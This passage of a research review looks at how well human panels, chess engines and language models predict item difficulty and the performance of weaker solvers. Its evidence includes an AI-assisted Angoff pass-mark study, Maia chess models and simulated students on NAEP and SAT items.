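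This pattern doesn't prove that judges are biased, because unbiased judges who are unsure would produce it too. Suppose the share of solvers who get an item right has a standard deviation of 20 points across items, and a judge's ratings correlate with it at 0.5. The ratings with the smallest squared error then have a standard deviation of only 10 points, and they will be too high for the hardest items and too low for the easiest. To check for miscalibration, a designer should group the items by rating instead of by real difficulty. If solvers get 20% right on the items that judges rated 0.40, the designer can lower future ratings near 0.40.

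Tavakol and colleagues report that the American National Research Council concluded that the Angoff method was "fundamentally flawed", and that the National Academy of Education called the necessary judgements "virtually impossible to make". Defenders replied that no known alternative was as easy to use, as technically sound and as well researched. Tavakol and colleagues got more encouraging results when eight clinical academics rated two 90-question tests that 358 final-year medical students took. The average ratings correlated strongly with the chances of success that an item response model gave for a student at the pass mark, and the judges were fairly consistent. The comparison with the model is based on van der Linden's check and, like it, tests whether the ratings are consistent, not whether the total is right.

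Discussion makes judges agree more, but it may not make them more accurate. In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) cite a study in which discussion without test results reduced disagreement within panels but brought their estimates no closer to the actual proportions of correct answers. They also simulated 4,900 panels with a known true pass mark. A second round in which influential judges swayed the others made practically no difference to the panels' accuracy, and agreement within a panel explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The simulated judges' errors averaged out to zero across panels, so the simulation left out mistakes that nearly all experts share, which would make agreement an even worse guide to accuracy.

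Showing judges real results may help more than discussion. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges a rating scale marked with items whose difficulty was already known, and the judges' average ratings correlated with item difficulty at 0.65 to 0.73. *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* (Attali, Saldivia and colleagues, 2014) recommends having experts compare items with one another, because independent ratings have mostly produced disappointing results. Comparisons only rank the items, so predicting scores still requires some items with known results to anchor the ranking.

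### Knowing the answer and the curse of expertise

The most common explanation for experts' errors is the curse of expertise, the tendency of people who know a task well to forget how hard it is for beginners. The name comes from a 1999 paper by Pamela Hinds. In her first study, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In her second, she manipulated expertise experimentally, so that pre-existing differences between experts and novices could not explain the result. In both studies, people with more expertise predicted novices' times less accurately, and techniques meant to keep them from underestimating did little to help.

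This is good evidence that expertise can make predictions about novices worse. But Hinds measured predictions of time, and a person can misjudge how long beginners will take while judging correctly how many will succeed. The curse of knowledge would also only make judges too optimistic. It could explain why they are too optimistic about hard items, but uncertainty could explain both that and why they are too pessimistic about easy ones.

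Research on judges' own knowledge gives the idea some support. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 items before rating them, and the judges gave significantly lower ratings to the items they had got wrong. Perhaps an item seems easier to people who know the answer. But items that experts get wrong are probably harder for candidates too, in which case the lower ratings are correct. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) worried about the opposite error, where an item looks too hard to a judge who doesn't know its subject. They concluded that requiring judges to rate every item could push pass marks down.

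Panels often receive the answer key with the items, which makes both problems harder to see. If judges first attempt the items without the key, the designer at least learns which ratings come from people who could not answer. This works less well when the judge is a frontier model, since it may answer nearly every item correctly.

### Ten teachers and five language models

*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) compared a human panel with an AI panel at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. The exam had 120 four-option questions on biochemistry, molecular biology, genetics and pharmacology, and 73 second-year students took it. Ten faculty members who had taught the curriculum for at least two years attended two one-hour training sessions. They then rated every question independently in a single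 round, without discussion.

The AI panel consisted of one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Grok), DeepSeek and Google. Each received the same information as the faculty: the questions with the correct answers, slides explaining the method, and the students' previous grades. The researchers told each model to act as a faculty expert and ran it once. The OpenAI model appears as GPT-5.2 in some parts of the paper and GPT-5.4 in others, which makes the test hard to repeat exactly.

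| | Ten faculty judges | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass mark | 69.13% | 68.94% |
| Lowest and highest individual pass marks | 59.23% and 81.21% | 66.18% and 72.15% |
| G coefficient | 0.738 | 0.823 |
| Φ coefficient | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Root mean squared error of the pass mark | 2.33 points | 1.28 points |
| Correlation of ratings with the share of students who were right | 0.437 | 0.552 |
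| Pass mark after an allowance for measurement error | 64.67% | 64.48% |
| Students who passed | 52 of 73 | 52 of 73 |

The two panels' averages were almost the same, but the models agreed with one another more closely than the teachers did. The strictest teacher alone would have set a pass mark 22 points (26 questions) higher than the most lenient teacher. The highest and lowest models differed by six points (about seven questions).

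### Why agreement among the models is not accuracy

The G and Φ coefficients measure how reproducible a panel's ratings are. For a panel of *n* judges, the G coefficient is:

G = item variance / (item variance + interaction variance / *n*)

Item variance reflects the differences in difficulty that the judges agree on. Interaction variance reflects individual judges' views of particular items, along with random error. For the faculty, item variance was 58.94 and interaction variance was 209.50. Dividing the interaction variance by the ten judges gives 20.95, so G = 58.94 / (58.94 + 20.95) = 0.738. The Φ coefficient is lower because it also counts differences in the judges' overall strictness as error. With 20 judges, the faculty's G coefficient would rise to 0.849.

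These formulas don't use students' answers. If five copies of one model all gave the same rating to each item, they would have a perfect G coefficient (as long as the ratings varied between items), even if the ratings had nothing to do with how students performed. Despite its name, the root mean squared error is also calculated from disagreement among the judges, so Kassab and colleagues are wrong to treat the models' lower figure at one point as a sign of improved accuracy. Elsewhere they caution that the models may agree partly because of similar training data and design.

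Models can agree with one another and still differ from people in which items are hard for them. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested 12 configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models on Spanish specialty-access exams. All 12 were right on the same 80.7% of the items, but the correlation between item difficulty for the models and for human candidates was only 0.40.

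The correlations with real results are the only direct evidence of accuracy in the medical-school comparison. The correlation was higher for the models (0.552) than for the faculty (0.437), but with 120 items the gap could easily be due to chance, and Kassab and colleagues did not test it. Neither panel's ratings were much use for predicting individual items. Compared with predicting the same average share of right answers for every item, using the models' ratings with the best straight-line correction would reduce the typical error by about 17%, and the faculty's ratings would reduce it by about 10%.

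The identical pass rates add almost no evidence of agreement beyond the similar averages. Before deciding who passed, the researchers lowered both pass marks by about 4.5 points, to 64.67% and 64.48%, to allow for measurement error in the exam. On a 120-question exam, those marks equal 77.6 and 77.4 questions. Either way, a student needs 78 right answers, so the two panels would have passed the same students whoever took the exam. The paper reports this as perfect individual-level agreement.

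### What the equal averages hide

The panels disagreed a good deal about individual questions. Kassab and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −2.21 to 2.91 points for the average difference between the two panels' ratings. With 120 questions, that interval implies that the differences on single questions had a standard deviation of about 14 points. If those differences followed a bell curve, the panels were more than nine points apart on about half of the questions. The reported figures also imply that the two sets of ratings correlated at less than 0.3, so each panel's ratings were closer to the students' results than to the other panel's ratings.

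The two panels made largely different errors, some of which would cancel out in an average, so a mixed panel is more attractive than replacing one panel with the other. Judging by the published figures, ratings averaged across both panels would have correlated with the students' results at a little over 0.6, higher than either panel alone. This estimate rests on one set of 120 items and one run of each model, so it is worth testing on another exam.

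The panels' overall averages may match partly because both panels saw past grades. If those grades suggest that weaker students get about two-thirds of questions right, a judge can set ratings around that level without understanding which questions are hard. Kassab and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend testing models with and without the grades. A designer without past results for the target population shouldn't expect a model to estimate the average as closely as these panels matched each other.

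The study also doesn't show whether 69% was a good prediction for borderline students. The correlations use the results of all 73 students, who averaged 74.6%, but an item that separates strong students from weak ones may be much harder for the borderline group than for the whole class. The definition of that group was also circular, because it described a student who knows enough for a borderline pass but struggles to score above the cut-off, which the judges were supposed to set.

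The models described this student differently when the researchers asked them to explain their ratings. GPT and Claude described someone who can manage basic material but is less reliable on complex questions. Grok focused on common mistakes, and DeepSeek on grades near the pass threshold. MedGemma, the Google model, did not describe a student and explained its ratings by the difficulty of the question. The models gave these explanations after producing their ratings, so the explanations may not reflect how the models arrived at the ratings. Kato's *Interpreting the Minimally Competent Candidate in AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting* (2026), a published letter, later discussed the meaning of the borderline candidate, and the researchers replied to it.

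The school could use the earlier grades to pick out students close to the pass threshold and compare their answers with both panels' ratings. Picking students who scored close to 69% on the exam itself would not test the ratings, because those students would average about 69% by construction. With 25 students near the threshold, the share of right answers on a single item would have a standard error of up to ten percentage points, too large to judge most individual ratings. The students' average score over all 120 items would be much more precise, and would show whether the panels had set the overall level too high or too low.

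## Chess engines and the moves of weaker players

Chess researchers have plenty of data on weaker players, whereas a medical school may have too few borderline students to check predictions about single questions. By 2020, people were playing more than a million games a day on Lichess, a free chess website that publishes the moves and the players' ratings. A rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The average rating on Lichess was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Chess programs, known as engines, have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, so researchers can test how well a far stronger player predicts the moves of weaker ones.

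There are two ways to adapt a chess engine to predict weaker players' moves. One is to handicap it, either by limiting how far ahead it searches or by using a copy saved early in its training. The other is to train a neural network on games between players of one level, so that it learns to copy their moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) compared the two approaches on the same positions.

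### Handicapped engines against Maia

The researchers sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. For each band, they drew 10,000 test games from December 2019, a month they had kept out of the training data. They discarded each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band. An engine's score was the share of positions in which it chose the move the person played.

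They tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, and eight versions of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, saved at different stages of training. For the second approach they built Maia, a set of nine networks that each learned from 12 million games in one rating band. Maia's design is similar to Leela's, but it was trained to predict the move a person played rather than the move most likely to win. It also doesn't use search, and outputs the move its network gives the highest probability.

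| Engine | Highest share of moves matched | Rating band where it scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

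Maia scored lowest, at 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. The best score of any Stockfish or Leela version in any rating band was also 46%.

Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players rated at or slightly above the level it was trained on, and less accurately for players further above or below. One mid-strength version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Every version of Stockfish predicted 1900-rated players best, even when handicapped with a shallow search. Among the Stockfish versions, one of the strongest was also the best at predicting weak players. Weak players often make the best move, especially when it is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Handicapping an engine makes it miss some of those moves without making its mistakes more like people's.

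### Why the mistakes don't match

Stockfish at depth 5 checks the next few moves thoroughly and ignores what comes after them. Unlike a beginner, it hardly ever leaves its queen where the opponent can take it at once, but it can miss a longer trap that an experienced amateur knows from earlier games. An early copy of Leela makes mistakes because its network is still close to its random starting point. Neither kind of error has much to do with habit, inattention or half-learned rules. A designer could remove the level error by tuning such an engine to win half its games against 1100-rated players, but its error profile would still differ from theirs.

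Adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. The network alone picks the move that players of a given level are most likely to play. Search then looks ahead and rejects that move if it loses a piece, even though a player at that level might well have played it.

The damage depends on how far the search can depart from the network's predictions. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) varied how much weight the search gave to Maia's predictions of human moves.

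| Weight on predicted human moves | Players rated 1100 | Players rated 1500 | Players rated 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

A search that stayed close to the human moves helped a little, and it helped most with the strongest players, who probably calculate more themselves. With a low weight, accuracy fell most for the weakest players.

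### Predicting mistakes

Nine separate networks can give erratic predictions, for example that players rated 1300 will find a move that players rated 1400 will miss. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. It correctly predicted 53.25% of moves on average across three skill groups, against 51.39% for the best single Maia network. This comparison overstates the gain because it uses the same Maia network for players of all levels. Using the best of the tested Maia networks for each group would give 52.4%, which cuts the gain from 1.9 points to about 0.8.

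Maia-2 improved more clearly in consistency. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

Both generations of Maia generally predicted human moves less accurately the worse the moves were. Tang and colleagues explain that people try to avoid mistakes and that bad moves are more random than good ones. Maia-2's average accuracy of 53% therefore overstates how well it predicts errors, which are often what a designer most wants to know about.

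Always predicting the most likely move makes a model overestimate weaker players even more. Suppose 40% of 1100-rated players find the right move in a position, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six blunders. The model will predict the right move because it is the most common choice, although most players blunder. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate when they stick to their most likely moves, because individual players' mistakes average out. This may also be why most Maia networks were best at predicting players rated slightly above the band they were trained on.

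A designer who wants to know how often people will err should use all the model's probabilities, which in this example would give a 60% chance of a blunder. A simulated player can do the same by drawing each move at random according to those probabilities. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) did this with a network called Allie and tested several engines in 7,483 live games against people. Against opponents rated about 1100, Allie played at a level of 1134, while the Maia network closest to the opponent's rating played at 1251.

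Without search, Allie was far too weak for experts, playing at 2136 against opponents rated 2500. A version that searched longer in positions where people would think longer played at 2528 against them. Across all ratings, its level was off by an average of 49 points, compared with 127 without search, though it matched almost the same share of human moves (55.9% against 55.7%). But against players rated 1100, it played at 1196, further above their level than the version without search.

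Another option is to predict errors directly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as lowering the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The best network was right 71.7% of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders. It used the players' ratings and remaining time as well as the position. Maia did far worse on this task than the specialised networks.

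They then took positions that many people had faced and predicted whether more than 10% of those people had blundered. Accuracy rose to 76.9%, perhaps because grouping the decisions removes some noise. This task is close to predicting an item's difficulty for a population, and the result suggests that designers can predict which items a group will find hard more reliably than whether one person will fail on one occasion. The test covered mostly openings and endgames, where exact positions recur.

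### A reported gain of 25%

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess by 25%* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses textbook principles instead of a large network. The program tracks how often each type of piece has moved and whether a player is following strategies such as controlling the centre or castling early. Simple classifiers use this information to predict whether a player will make a given move. The researchers trained them on the openings of 5,000 games between players rated 1200 to 1600. The best classifiers were right about 83% of the time, compared with 47% to 53% for a version of Maia retrained on openings.

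These figures measure different tasks. The classifiers made a yes-or-no classification of one move at a time, on data balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. Maia's figures appear to be the usual share of positions in which it picked the right move out of all the legal ones. If a position has 30 legal moves, and a classifier flags 80% of the moves that people play and 20% of those they don't, it will flag about six wrong moves. Someone choosing at random among the flagged moves would find the right one only about 13% of the time. Ranking the moves by score would do better, but when Skidanov and colleagues tried to estimate how likely each move was, they couldn't match Maia. Their result doesn't show that textbook principles predict human moves better than Maia does.

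### Results from 2026

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human players' moves in a test on 884,049 positions from fast games. Allie with search scored 55.9%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia model closest in rating 51.6%. GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, scored 53.7%, perhaps because its training text included many human games.

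Most of Maia-3's improvement came from better predictions of strong players' moves. For players with low and intermediate ratings, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%, and a larger network helped much less than it did for strong players. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent play, which no model could predict fully. A model that predicts only half of a weak player's moves may therefore be close to the best possible. In other fields, designers can estimate this limit by giving weaker solvers some of the same items twice and counting how often their answers change.

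Some apparent randomness comes from information the model lacks. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gains for weak players. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports that giving another model the last 20 moves added 5.24 percentage points, and including the time on the clock added another 2.38. A forecast of how novices will do on a test may likewise miss errors caused by rushing or by what happened on earlier items.

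Imitating one person takes much more data about that person. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting Maia to an individual improves accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points if at least 5,000 of the player's games are available, but doesn't work with about 1,000. A newer method matches a new player to a set of prototype players, but it needs about 2,500 games from each prototype (*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, 2026).

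### Weak moves from a model that knows better

A model can copy a novice's mistakes even when it represents information the novice would miss. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from Maia-2's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. The network still represented the threats when imitating weak players, but often chose moves that didn't address them.

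The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. They made a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the retraining used only the network's activity at the highest rating setting, so most of the recovery didn't depend on teaching the layer to correct low-rated play. The concepts cover only the current board position, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-range planning.

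This hidden knowledge may not matter for predicting moves in ordinary games. It matters more when a designer uses a simulated novice in situations the records don't cover, such as testing whether a hint or explanation would help. The simulated novice might respond well to a hint because the model already contains knowledge that a real novice would still have to learn.

### What carries over to other evaluations

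The chess results favour collecting weaker solvers' answers over handicapping a strong solver. Giving a frontier model less time to think is similar to limiting Stockfish's depth, and the resulting errors may not look like a novice's. Weakening a language model until it reaches a target score may have the same problem. Training simulated students on real pupils' answers is closer to Maia's approach.

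Few fields have as much data as Maia used, which was 12 million games per rating band. An exam question might have answers from only a few hundred people, and Zhang and colleagues found that even Allie's performance was limited mainly by the number of human games available. Chess also has a short list of legal moves and an exact, constantly updated measure of skill. In contrast, a customer describing a billing problem can say almost anything, and no rating separates slightly confused customers from very confused ones. Researchers would have to build such a measure before they could train a model for each level of confusion or check that each model had learned the right level.

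Checking a simulated novice takes far less data than training one. A designer can have some real novices answer a set of items, then compare their answers with predictions from the simulated novice and from the same model at full strength. If the full-strength model predicts the novices better, the simulation has the same fault as Stockfish with a limited search.

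## Simulated students and the difficulty of exam questions

The difficulty of a new exam question is unknown until people have answered it. Testing organisations usually measure it by adding new questions to real exams and waiting for enough answers, which is expensive, can take months and may leak the questions. Designers of AI evaluations have the same problem when they want to know which items novices or human raters will get wrong. A language model can produce an estimate in minutes, and researchers have checked such estimates against real exam results.

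They get difficulty from a language model in four ways:

1. They ask the model how hard an item is, for instance by having it estimate the share of students who will answer correctly. AI pass-mark panels work this way.
2. They have models take the exam themselves, and count the items that models get wrong as hard.
3. They use proficiency prompts to make a model answer as students of several levels, then fit an item response model to the simulated answers.
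4. They train a model on real students' answers or on items of known difficulty.

Only training requires data from real students.

### Asking how hard an item is

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on four sets of questions with known difficulty. The sets contained 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge tests of English reading, 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and 1,385 SAT maths questions. The models saw each question with its correct answer and rated its difficulty. The table gives the rank correlations between the ratings and the real difficulties.

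| Model | Medical | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average, although GPT-5 answered more of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't reliably estimate difficulty better. That is true of the averages, but on the medical items each newer GPT model in the table did better than the one before. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) found that the trend continued with Claude Opus 5, whose ratings had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.44 on 201 items from the same medical collection and 0.49 on 158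 items from an exam for physician assistants.

GPT-5's poor result on SAT maths may have more to do with level error than with ranking. The SAT items have only three difficulty labels (easy, medium and hard), and a model that labels nearly everything easy can't put items in order. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on 217 reading and writing items from a college admission test. GPT-5 gave the label "easy" to all the easy items, 89% of the medium ones and 57% of the hard ones, and it never used the label "hard". The newer GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 3 of the 65 hard items, while the older GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 28.

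GPT-5's labels were still informative. It called 36 items "medium", and 28 of those were actually hard and none were easy. A designer who had checked the model against some items of known difficulty could have read "medium" as "hard". GPT-5's rank correlation with the real labels was 0.46, not far below the 0.50 that GPT-4.1 reached with default settings. More reasoning made the level error worse. GPT-5's agreement score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning effort to 0.20 with medium effort.

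Asking a model which of two items is harder avoids the problem of labels. Xiong and colleagues had six open-weight models compare pairs of medical items, and combined the results into a ranking. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached a correlation of 0.42 on the medical licensing items, compared with 0.35 when it rated items one at a time. On the physician assistant exam the gain was smaller, from 0.41 to 0.44. Most models came within about 5% of their final accuracy after 10 to 15 comparisons per item. More comparisons didn't help the weakest model on the physician assistant exam, which had a correlation of 0.06 after both five and forty comparisons per item.

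Averaging the ratings of several models has limited benefit because models agree with each other more than with students. In Li and colleagues' tests, combining the 14 best models raised the correlation on SAT maths from 0.56 to 0.66. On the medical items, adding weaker models to the best one immediately lowered the correlation.

### Items that look too easy

The clearest evidence of level error comes from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 items from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with the official difficulties on the same scale. Every model underestimated difficulty on average. Most did so by about one point, GPT-4o by 1.8 points, and OpenAI's o3 by about three points, or two units on the exam's own difficulty scale.

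The best rank correlation in the main comparison was 0.37. Even with its best prompt, each model had a larger typical error (1.40 to 2.25 points) than a baseline that gave every question the average difficulty (1.19 points). Llama 3 came closest to that baseline, but mostly by rating nearly every question close to the middle, and its rank correlation was only 0.10. The researchers translated the questions into English and replaced diagrams with text descriptions, so the models may have missed some of what made the questions hard or easy for pupils.

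Even after a correction for level error, the ratings would be of limited use for single items, because they rank items by difficulty only weakly. If the best model's Pearson correlation with difficulty was also about 0.37, the best straight-line correction would reduce the typical error by only 7% compared with giving every item the average difficulty.

Ranking items accurately by difficulty doesn't guarantee accurate difficulty estimates either. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite a result by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025), who estimated item difficulty from GPT-3.5's answers. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human difficulty, but their typical error was 1.90 units on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. Under the Rasch model, an error of that size could turn a 50% chance of success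 into a predicted 87%.

### Using a model's own mistakes

Having models take a test gave Li and colleagues only a weak guide to which questions people find hard. They treated their 21 models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to the answers to estimate each question's difficulty. The estimates had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.13 on the medical items, 0.31 on English reading, 0.30 on SAT reading and writing, and 0.39 on SAT maths. Li and colleagues describe this as worse than asking the models to rate difficulty. It is worse than the best models' ratings, but almost the same as the average model's.

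The main obstacle is that the models answer too many questions correctly, and a strong solver's correct answers reveal little about difficulty. More than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the hardest third of the medical items.

In *The answer may vary*, Buhl (2025) gave 60 anaesthesiology questions to clinical fellows, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, and to five models, which each answered them a hundred times. The fellows averaged 57% and the models between 58% and 85%. The share of right answers on each question correlated weakly with the fellows' for three models (0.28 to 0.29) and not at all for the two highest-scoring models. With only 60 questions, a correlation of 0.28 has a margin of error of about 0.25, so the difference between the two groups of models could be due to chance. Repeating the questions added little for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, which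 gave consistent answers.

A model's difficulty ratings only weakly predict which items that model will fail. Li and colleagues paired items a model had got wrong with items it had got right. On average, the models rated the failed item as harder in 56% of pairs, against 50% by chance. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

### Telling a model to be a weaker student

Li and colleagues told their models to answer as a weak, average or strong student, without describing what such a student would know. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 91.4% of the SAT maths items right when told to answer as a weak student, and 92.4% without the instruction.

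The prompts did improve the models' difficulty ratings when the researchers averaged the ratings across prompts. The average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Single prompts helped in some cases and hurt in others, so Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful imitation of students. The SAT labels may also contribute, because an average of several ratings can fall between "easy" and "medium" and so separate items that a model would otherwise rate as equally easy. The gains were larger on the SAT items (0.09 and 0.10) than on the medical ones (0.03).

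Wang and colleagues found a similar mix of effects. When they asked GPT-4.1 to rate items as a weak student, it correctly identified many more of the hard items but fewer of the easy ones, and its rank correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.47. The prompt mainly raised its difficulty ratings. GPT-5 had more to gain from such a shift, and its agreement with the real labels rose from 0.14 to 0.43.

Some models react far too strongly to proficiency prompts. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) placed 11 models on the same ability scale as American pupils, using 489 items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) for grades 4, 8 and 12. The study then told the models to answer as an average pupil in a given grade, which should have put them at the 50th percentile. On grade 4 reading, o3-mini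 stayed above the 99th percentile, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th to the 5th. Mistral-7B came reasonably close on reading, between the 55th and 69th percentiles, but no combination of model and prompt worked for both subjects and all grades.

The most detailed prompt in that study told the model to consider whether an average pupil would probably answer correctly and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer. This prompt changed scores the most, but a model that followed it perfectly would answer every question correctly on a test where 60% of pupils get each question right. Chess networks that always play the most likely move overestimate weak players for the same reason.

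Work by Benedetto and colleagues in 2024 gave early evidence that stronger models might be worse at simulating students. They scored models on whether accuracy rose steadily with the ability named in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 0.74 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.86 on a set of science questions. But Benedetto and colleagues had developed their main prompt with a version of GPT-3.5 and found that each model needed its own prompt, so GPT-4's lower score may partly reflect a prompt that suited the older model.

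Written answers have the same problem. Quesen (2026) used two models to generate pupils' answers to five NAEP reading questions at six levels of ability. *If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student*, a presentation from the American research organisation WestEd, reports the results. One model was trained on real answers and the other was prompted with examples. Neither wrote convincing low-ability answers. The trained model cited evidence from the text in 70% to 100% of its answers at levels where pupils should show limited ability. Quesen concludes that such answers score too high and make questions look easier than they are, especially difficult open-ended ones. The study was small, with ten answers per question at each level, and she dropped one of the five questions because the model's answers to it didn't vary meaningfully.

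Describing the population in other ways may not help either. Brant and colleagues told four models which of seven countries the student came from, and the difficulty ratings shifted only slightly and inconsistently. A designer can't assume that naming a group in the prompt will produce estimates for that group.

### Simulated classrooms

Acquaye and colleagues got much better results from proficiency prompts by simulating whole classes. They used 631 multiple-choice maths items from NAEP, which publishes the share of pupils who got each one right. A simulated class of 300 had 75 pupils at the lowest of NAEP's four levels, 105 at the second, 75 at the third and 45 at the top. For each pupil, the model answered every item once, following a description of what pupils at that level can do.

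Suppose the simulated pupils at the four levels get an item right 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the time. The predicted success rate for the class is then 0.25 × 20 + 0.35 × 45 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.15 × 90, or about 52%. The method depends on these rates varying from item to item. If the model answers every item correctly 95% of the time regardless of the prompt, the designer can't use the results to rank the items by difficulty.

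The table shows how well the predicted success rates correlated with the real ones for six of the ten models.

| Model | Items the model itself got right | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
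| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Averaging three Gemma models raised the correlations to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82. The researchers picked those three because they had done best on the same items, so these figures are probably a little too high. Averaging all ten models, which required no selection, gave 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74.

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models which struggle with maths often simulate pupils better, though their results are mixed. The Gemma models simulated pupils better than the more accurate Qwen models, and Llama 3.3 70B, which got 92% of the items right, simulated them relatively poorly. But Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate as the larger Gemma 3 models and simulated pupils far worse. Among the Gemma models in the table, the most accurate were slightly better simulators on average than the least accurate. Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate model at 56%, was not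 among the three best simulators. The differences between model families are at least as large as any effect of being weak at maths, so a designer should test several models rather than pick the one with the lowest score.

Larger classes and varied names both improved the results. With Gemma 2 9B, going from 50 unnamed pupils to 300 raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.69. Giving the 50 pupils varied first names instead raised it to 0.72, while giving them all the same name made almost no difference. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why varied names help. One possibility is that they vary the prompt, which makes the model less likely to repeat the same answer. The researchers also warn that the names may trigger stereotypes about race and gender.

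### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ less than their headline figures of 0.28 (Li and colleagues) and 0.82 (Acquaye and colleagues) suggest. The 0.28 is an average over 21 models and four exams, while the 0.82 is for the best grade and the best group of models. On SAT maths alone, GPT-4o's ratings reached 0.65 when Li and colleagues averaged them over the proficiency prompts. The fairest comparison is probably between that 0.65 and the 0.72 to 0.74 that Acquaye and colleagues got from all ten of their models.

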